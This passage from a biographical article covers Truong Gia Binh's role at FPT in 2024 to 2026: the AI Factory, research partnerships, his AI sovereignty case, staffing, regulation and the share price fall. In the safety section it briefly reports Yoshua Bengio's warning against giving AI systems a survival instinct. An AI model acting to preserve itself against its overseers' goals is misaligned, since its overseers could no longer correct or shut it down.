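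The same letter confirms that in March 2026 the board still belonged to the advisory council and that Binh still headed it. Whether this was still true later in the year is less certain. On 18 July the prime minister held another meeting with companies, which submitted 81 groups of requests. *Thủ tướng chỉ đạo giải quyết dứt điểm, thiết thực, hiệu quả* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, reports that the Finance Ministry compiled 53 of them beforehand and that ten companies and associations raised the other 28 at the meeting. The prime minister wanted every reply published so that companies could judge it. The newspaper reported the results on 21 August.

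In July, the Finance Ministry was collecting and sorting requests much as Board IV does. That may mean the board now has a smaller role, but ministries have long gathered such requests for meetings of this kind. Binh probably still heads the board in late 2026, though the last firm evidence is from the spring.

### Honours

Binh's two main international honours both come from Japan, FPT's most important early software market. In May 2013 Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper group, gave him its Nikkei Asia Prize for regional growth, making him the first Vietnamese businessman to receive it. Nikkei honoured him for developing Vietnam's IT industry as well as his own company. Yasuhiko Torii, a member of the jury, singled out his part in founding VINASA and in building a university to train IT workers.

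On 29 April 2026 the Japanese government announced that it would award Binh the Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Neck Ribbon, the order's third class. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credited him with helping to promote economic exchanges between Japan and Vietnam (*2026 Spring Conferment of Decorations on Foreign Nationals*, 2026).

FPT gives broader grounds for the decoration. Its announcement, FPT (2026), credits him with opening the Japanese market to Vietnam's software industry. Ambassador Ito Naoki presented the decoration in Hanoi on 10 July, and in its account of the ceremony FPT adds digital transformation, training and cultural exchange. FPT quotes the ambassador as saying that Binh's greatest achievement was "his pioneering vision in investing in and expanding large-scale business operations in Japan".

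In February 2010, the *Post* newspaper and technology journalists from more than 30 publications announced that they had voted Binh one of Vietnam's ten leading figures in information technology for 2000 to 2009.

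## Artificial intelligence and his present role, 2024 to 2026

In December 2026 Binh, 70, still chairs FPT's board, and Nguyen Van Khoa is chief executive. Binh is also the largest individual shareholder, with about 6.85% of the shares, according to Hà Linh (2026), in *Một Phó Giáo sư* ("An associate professor"). The percentage is an estimate. He held 117.3 million shares on 30 June, and in September FPT gave shareholders one new share for every ten they owned. Ngọc Ly (2026), in *Ông Trương Gia Bình sắp nhận gần 130 tỷ đồng cổ tức*, estimates his holding at about 129 million shares, assuming he has neither bought nor sold any since June.

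A chairman has limited personal power under Vietnamese company law. Shareholders vote on the main plans, and at the annual meeting in April 2026 they approved the strategy for 2026 to 2028, the year's business plan, the dividends and an additional board member, as FPT (2026) reported. The board prepares these proposals, appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves most large investments. The chairman sets the board's agenda, leads its meetings and checks that managers carry out its decisions. He has one vote, like other members, though his side wins a tie. The law also bars the chairman of a listed company from serving as its chief executive, so Binh could not hold both jobs again as he did in 2012.

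His influence therefore comes mostly from his standing as founder. In practice, he speaks for FPT on long-term strategy and national policy, while Khoa is responsible for its operations.

### The AI Factory

In April 2024 FPT announced that it would invest US$200 million in an "AI Factory" using Nvidia's technology. It opened the business that November, with data centres in Vietnam and Japan. FPT buys Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors, which perform the many parallel calculations that AI requires, and rents them to customers to build or run AI systems. The customers avoid the cost of buying chips and can keep their data in the country.

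The sum was a little under half of FPT's pre-tax profit for 2024, a serious commitment for the company but tiny beside the spending of the big American technology groups. It was also an unusual risk for FPT, which as an outsourcing firm could adjust its hiring as contracts came and went. A firm that rents out processors has to buy them first, and they lose value quickly as Nvidia releases better ones.

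FPT shared the risk in Japan, where the financial group SBI and the trading house Sumitomo each took 20% of the local unit. Both are also useful contacts, as a man from Sumitomo was when FPT was looking for its first Japanese customers. By mid-2026 customers were using more than 90% of the AI Factory's capacity. That figure must come from FPT. It shows that there is demand, but a nearly full data centre can still earn a poor return if rents have fallen. Nobody outside the company can judge how good the investment was without knowing the prices customers pay.

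Binh has also looked for partners in the Gulf. According to a press release carried by AAP in February 2026, FPT and the Viet Thai Group are working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to build AI infrastructure in Vietnam. Binh said in the release that Vietnam "cannot move forward alone" in fields such as semiconductors, AI and cloud computing, and needed partners it could trust. FPT has since become a global partner of OpenAI, according to a headline in *Le partenariat FPT* (Le Courrier du Vietnam, 2026).

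### Research agreements in Canada and Denmark

On 13 August 2026 FPT signed a new agreement with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The two had worked together since 2020. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam tech giant FPT partners with top AI research institute* (2026) credits the partnership with 162 scientific publications, 126 of them in leading journals or conferences, as well as five patents and the training of 80 young researchers. The new agreement covers foundation models (large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks), AI agents, AI that controls machines, and uses of AI in safety and cybersecurity.

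The publication count is respectable for a company that mostly sells services. At the signing, however, Vietnam's Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung urged both sides to move from purely academic research towards core technologies, patents and products they could sell (Viet Nam News, *FPT, Canada’s Mila deepen partnership to advance AI development in Việt Nam*, 2026). Khoa promised concrete programmes.

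The agreement with the Niels Bohr Institute, the University of Copenhagen's physics institute, is at a much earlier stage. It is a memorandum of understanding on quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales to compute, measure or communicate. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *FPT hợp tác với viện nghiên cứu lượng tử* (2026) reported it on 20 October, during a state visit to Denmark by To Lam, Vietnam's president and Party leader. The partners will look for joint projects in quantum materials, chip components and photonics (the technology of controlling light), but have not yet agreed to fund any. They will also exchange doctoral students and scientists. Pham Minh Tuan, who heads FPT Software, signed for FPT.

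### The case for AI sovereignty

Binh launched the Au Lac AI Alliance in Hanoi on 20 June 2025. He chairs the alliance, which is named after an ancient Vietnamese kingdom. At the launch, he made his case for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI models, data and computing power it depends on. The alliance has 21 founding members, including government agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's 1st AI Alliance launched*. Some of the companies, such as CMC and the state-owned VNPT, compete with FPT.

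Binh began the speech, *Ra mắt Liên minh AI Âu Lạc* (2025), with national security. Iran and Israel were then at war, and he described the conflict as a war of technology. He argued that Vietnam could not defend itself unless it mastered technology, and AI in particular. He then turned to Vietnam's aim of joining the world's most advanced countries by 2045, which he thought would require powerful AI, strong government, international cooperation and its own intellectual property. He pointed out that the prime minister had just put AI first on a list of 11 strategic technologies, as the one that supports the other ten.

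He turned next to money, which the great powers were investing on a scale that Vietnam could not match. He gave the example of the Japanese group SoftBank, which planned to buy 10,000 processors. He proposed mobilising people instead, in the spirit of the "people's war" of Vietnam's military history. Children would learn AI from the first year of school, the whole workforce would learn to use it, and universities and institutes would together build a language model under Vietnamese control.

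Binh called data the country's greatest weakness. A language model learns from huge quantities of text, and far less of it exists in Vietnamese than in English. Good data is expensive, so he wanted many people to share the work of producing it. This is probably the most practical part of his plan. A large body of Vietnamese text would help every member of the alliance, but no single company has much reason to pay for something its competitors can also use. FPT's *Launch of the Au Lac AI Alliance* says the members intend to offer code, data and models free of charge, even for commercial use. The difficulty will be persuading banks, telecoms companies and ministries to share data that they regard as valuable or confidential.

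The security argument is convincing for government and military systems, where a foreign supplier could read sensitive data or cut off the service. It fits what FPT is building less well, because the AI Factory depends on American processors, whose export Washington controls. However, by sovereignty Binh seems to mean mainly control over models and data, using hardware from friendly countries, rather than self-sufficiency. In August 2025 he told Thang Quang and Thai Ha (2025), in *Vietnam's leading tech firm suggests ways for country to become AI powerhouse*, that the alliance would learn from open-source software around the world and add Vietnamese characteristics. He also wanted AI to preserve the country's language and way of life.

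That approach is also far cheaper than building everything at home, which matters if capital is as scarce as he says. FPT rents out computing power in Vietnam and installs AI systems for Vietnamese customers, so it would gain business if the government and local companies preferred domestic suppliers. Binh therefore has a commercial interest in his argument, though it may still be right.

In the same interview, Binh compared the effort with FPT's push into software exports in 1998, but said that this time the company had the public's trust from the start. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Vietnam could sell programming because it had capable engineers who worked for low pay, but these advantages do little to cover the cost of processors or make up for a shortage of Vietnamese text.

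### Workers and foreign experts

On 7 May 2025 Binh spoke at the launch of an alliance to train people for the work that Resolution 57 would require. He said that while the world worried about AI taking jobs, Vietnam could become a global workforce in management and AI. According to the event's transcript, *Diễn đàn “Phát triển xung lực mới cho quốc gia”* (2025), he expected students to master technology, speak foreign languages and be able to work with the world's leading experts. In December 2024, Báo Trà Vinh (2024) had reported his similar view that people should see AI as an "ally", not a threat to their jobs.

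There is a reasonable case for this. Companies need people to connect AI to their existing systems, prepare their data and check the results, and FPT has spent a quarter of a century learning to do this kind of work for foreign clients. But AI can now do much of the simpler coding and testing that Vietnamese outsourcing began with. Vietnam will benefit overall only if it gains more from the new work than it loses from the old, and other countries with cheap engineers are competing for the same jobs.

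FPT's staff numbers give his forecast little support so far. *Vietnam’s FPT refutes online claim of 26,000 layoffs* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) cites audited accounts showing 54,110 employees at the end of 2025, 536 fewer than a year earlier. FPT used to grow by hiring, but that year its revenue rose by 11.6% with fewer staff. AI may have made its engineers more productive, or managers may have hired cautiously in a slower market.

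The fall was far smaller than the 26,000 job losses claimed on social media. Do Cao Bao called that claim false. In Index.vn's *Do Cao Bao* (2026), he points out that FPT Telecom, FPT Retail and FPT Trading use the FPT name although the group owns less than half of each. The false figure probably came from comparing a headcount that included these companies with one that excluded some or all of them. The same difference would explain why FPT reported more than 88,000 employees in July 2026. Khoa told shareholders in April that the company had not laid off anyone because of AI, according to Index.vn's *FPT CEO* (2026).

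Binh thinks Vietnam also needs to bring in talent from abroad. At a research forum in Ninh Binh on 30 July 2025, he proposed that the state pay half the income of international experts who came to work in Vietnam, with companies paying the rest. In his example, the state would pay US$250,000 to US$500,000 a year for an expert earning US$500,000 to US$1 million (FPT, 2025). A hundred experts at the top of that range would cost the state US$50 million a year.

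The subsidy could help Vietnamese companies hire people they could not otherwise afford. It would also help FPT, one of the few private companies in the country that could pay the other half. The state would sometimes pay for people a company would have hired anyway. FPT says in its report that the model has worked in many countries, but names none. Binh's other idea, from the August interview, was to send the best students to the world's leading AI centres. He compared it with the state scholarships that had taken him and other FPT founders to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Training students this way would take longer, and some would stay abroad, but more of the money would go to Vietnamese people at the start of their careers.

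### Safety and regulation

In his main speeches and interviews on AI, Binh says little about the dangers of the technology itself. He discusses neither AI safety nor AI regulation in the Au Lac speech or the August 2025 interview. In the May discussion he asked how Vietnam could issue permits faster than any other country while keeping data secure, a question about using AI in government. Báo Trà Vinh's article reports Bengio's advice not to give AI systems a survival instinct, because their goals might conflict with what people intended, while Binh's remark in the same article concerns jobs. He may well have spoken about the technology's dangers elsewhere, but they are not central to his public case for AI.

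His clearest intervention on regulation came in March 2026, when he signed a Board IV letter requesting lighter and later checks under the new AI law. He was passing on companies' requests, but he presumably agreed with them. The law had taken effect on 1 March, making Vietnam one of the first countries with a comprehensive AI law. By August the government had issued Decree 142, which sets out in detail how the law works.

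FPT has said more than its chairman has. In comments on the draft law in October 2025, FPT (2025) argued that the state should regulate AI systematically but leave room for innovation. It warned that Vietnam had too few people who understood both algorithms and the law, and that adopting the European Union's AI Act or international standards straight away would be hard even for highly developed countries. Khoa also promised to promote safe and responsible AI at the Mila signing, and the Au Lac alliance has made a similar commitment. In these statements, FPT and the alliance commit to general principles but do not say what they would refuse to build or how they would test a system before releasing it.

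### The fall in the share price

Investors have become much less confident in FPT while Binh has talked most about AI. By the annual meeting on 16 April 2026, the shares had fallen more than 23% since the start of the year and about 44% from their 2025 peak, according to Index.vn's *AGM season* (2026). They stood at VND56,000 on 26 October and touched about VND47,000 (US$1.80) on 18 November, the lowest price since June 2023 and over 45% below the end of 2025. Ngọc Ly adjusts the earlier price for the September share issue, so the new shares do not explain the drop.

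At VND47,000 a share, the company was worth about VND88,600 billion (US$3.4 billion) and Binh's holding about VND6,067 billion (US$230 million). He is due to receive a cash dividend of around VND129 billion (US$4.9 million) on 10 December.

FPT's market value fell from roughly twelve times its 2025 pre-tax profit to about seven times. Investors expected much less of the company's future than they had a year earlier. An obvious reason is the fear that AI will replace outsourced programming, and shareholders asked at the April meeting how the shift to AI would affect the company. FPT charges many clients for the days its engineers work, so if AI lets one engineer do the work of three, a client needs to buy fewer days. To make up the lost revenue, FPT would have to win more projects, charge for results or sell something else.

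It is hard to say how much of the fall in FPT's shares AI explains. Growth in overseas IT services had nearly halved in 2025, which would have hurt the shares of a company priced for rapid growth whether or not AI caused the slowdown. The two explanations also overlap, since clients may already be delaying orders while they work out what AI can do for them.

In April, Binh sympathised with shareholders over the falling share price and attributed it to high expectations. In Index.vn's *FPT deputy CEO says company has made significant efforts* (2026), he says international organisations have noted that few companies sustain double-digit growth for ten consecutive years, as FPT has. This claim cannot be true of revenue, which grew by less than 8% in 2020. His explanation also accounts better for why the shares were once expensive than for why they kept falling. Management said it would consider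 buying shares if market conditions were right.

His longer answer is that FPT must change its business. He told the meeting that every organisation had to become "AI-driven" to survive, and that FPT would become "AI-native" over the next five to ten years, basing its operations on AI. Kha Moc and Quang Nguyen (2026), in *FPT chairman says company undergoing strong 'rebirth'*, report that he expects FPT to compete with the world's leading digital transformation and AI companies within a decade. He thereby accepts much of the investors' argument, since FPT would not need a rebirth if its old business were safe. But the plan gives investors little to measure before the 2030s. Bao's remark that FPT would rather aim for 50 and reach 30 also applies here.

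### Why the 2026 results look smaller

FPT's revenue target for 2026 is VND58,580 billion, 16% below its 2025 revenue. The target is lower because the company no longer includes FPT Telecom, its broadband business, in its consolidated accounts.

FPT used to count all of FPT Telecom's revenue as its own because it treated the company as a subsidiary, even though the state owns most of the shares. It now records only its share of FPT Telecom's profit, as it does with its former retail and distribution subsidiaries.

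Telecommunications had supplied roughly a quarter of the group's revenue. Without it, the 2026 target implies growth of more than 10%. Profit before tax is affected less than revenue, because FPT still counts its own share of FPT Telecom's earnings and loses only the part belonging to other shareholders. The 2026 results should therefore be compared with 2025 figures recalculated without FPT Telecom, not added directly to the 2018 to 2025 series. Hà Linh reported in October that revenue and profit were still growing strongly in 2026. If so, the business was doing much better than its shares, although one year's results do not show whether AI will later shrink the outsourcing market.

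### A prize for young founders

In November 2026 Giả Hủ reported that Binh was offering US$1 million to young entrepreneurs and telling them to be more successful than FPT. This is probably the Au Lac Grand Prize, an award of the same amount that he had announced on 12 January for AI products owned by Vietnamese people, but the two may be separate awards. VietNamNet reports that the Au Lac winner will also get mentoring, strategic advice and help entering foreign markets, and that the organisers want responsible AI that can reach many users. If they are the same prize, the money comes from FPT rather than Binh himself, because the company's *Au Lac Grand Prize announces USD 1 million award* names FPT as the sponsor.
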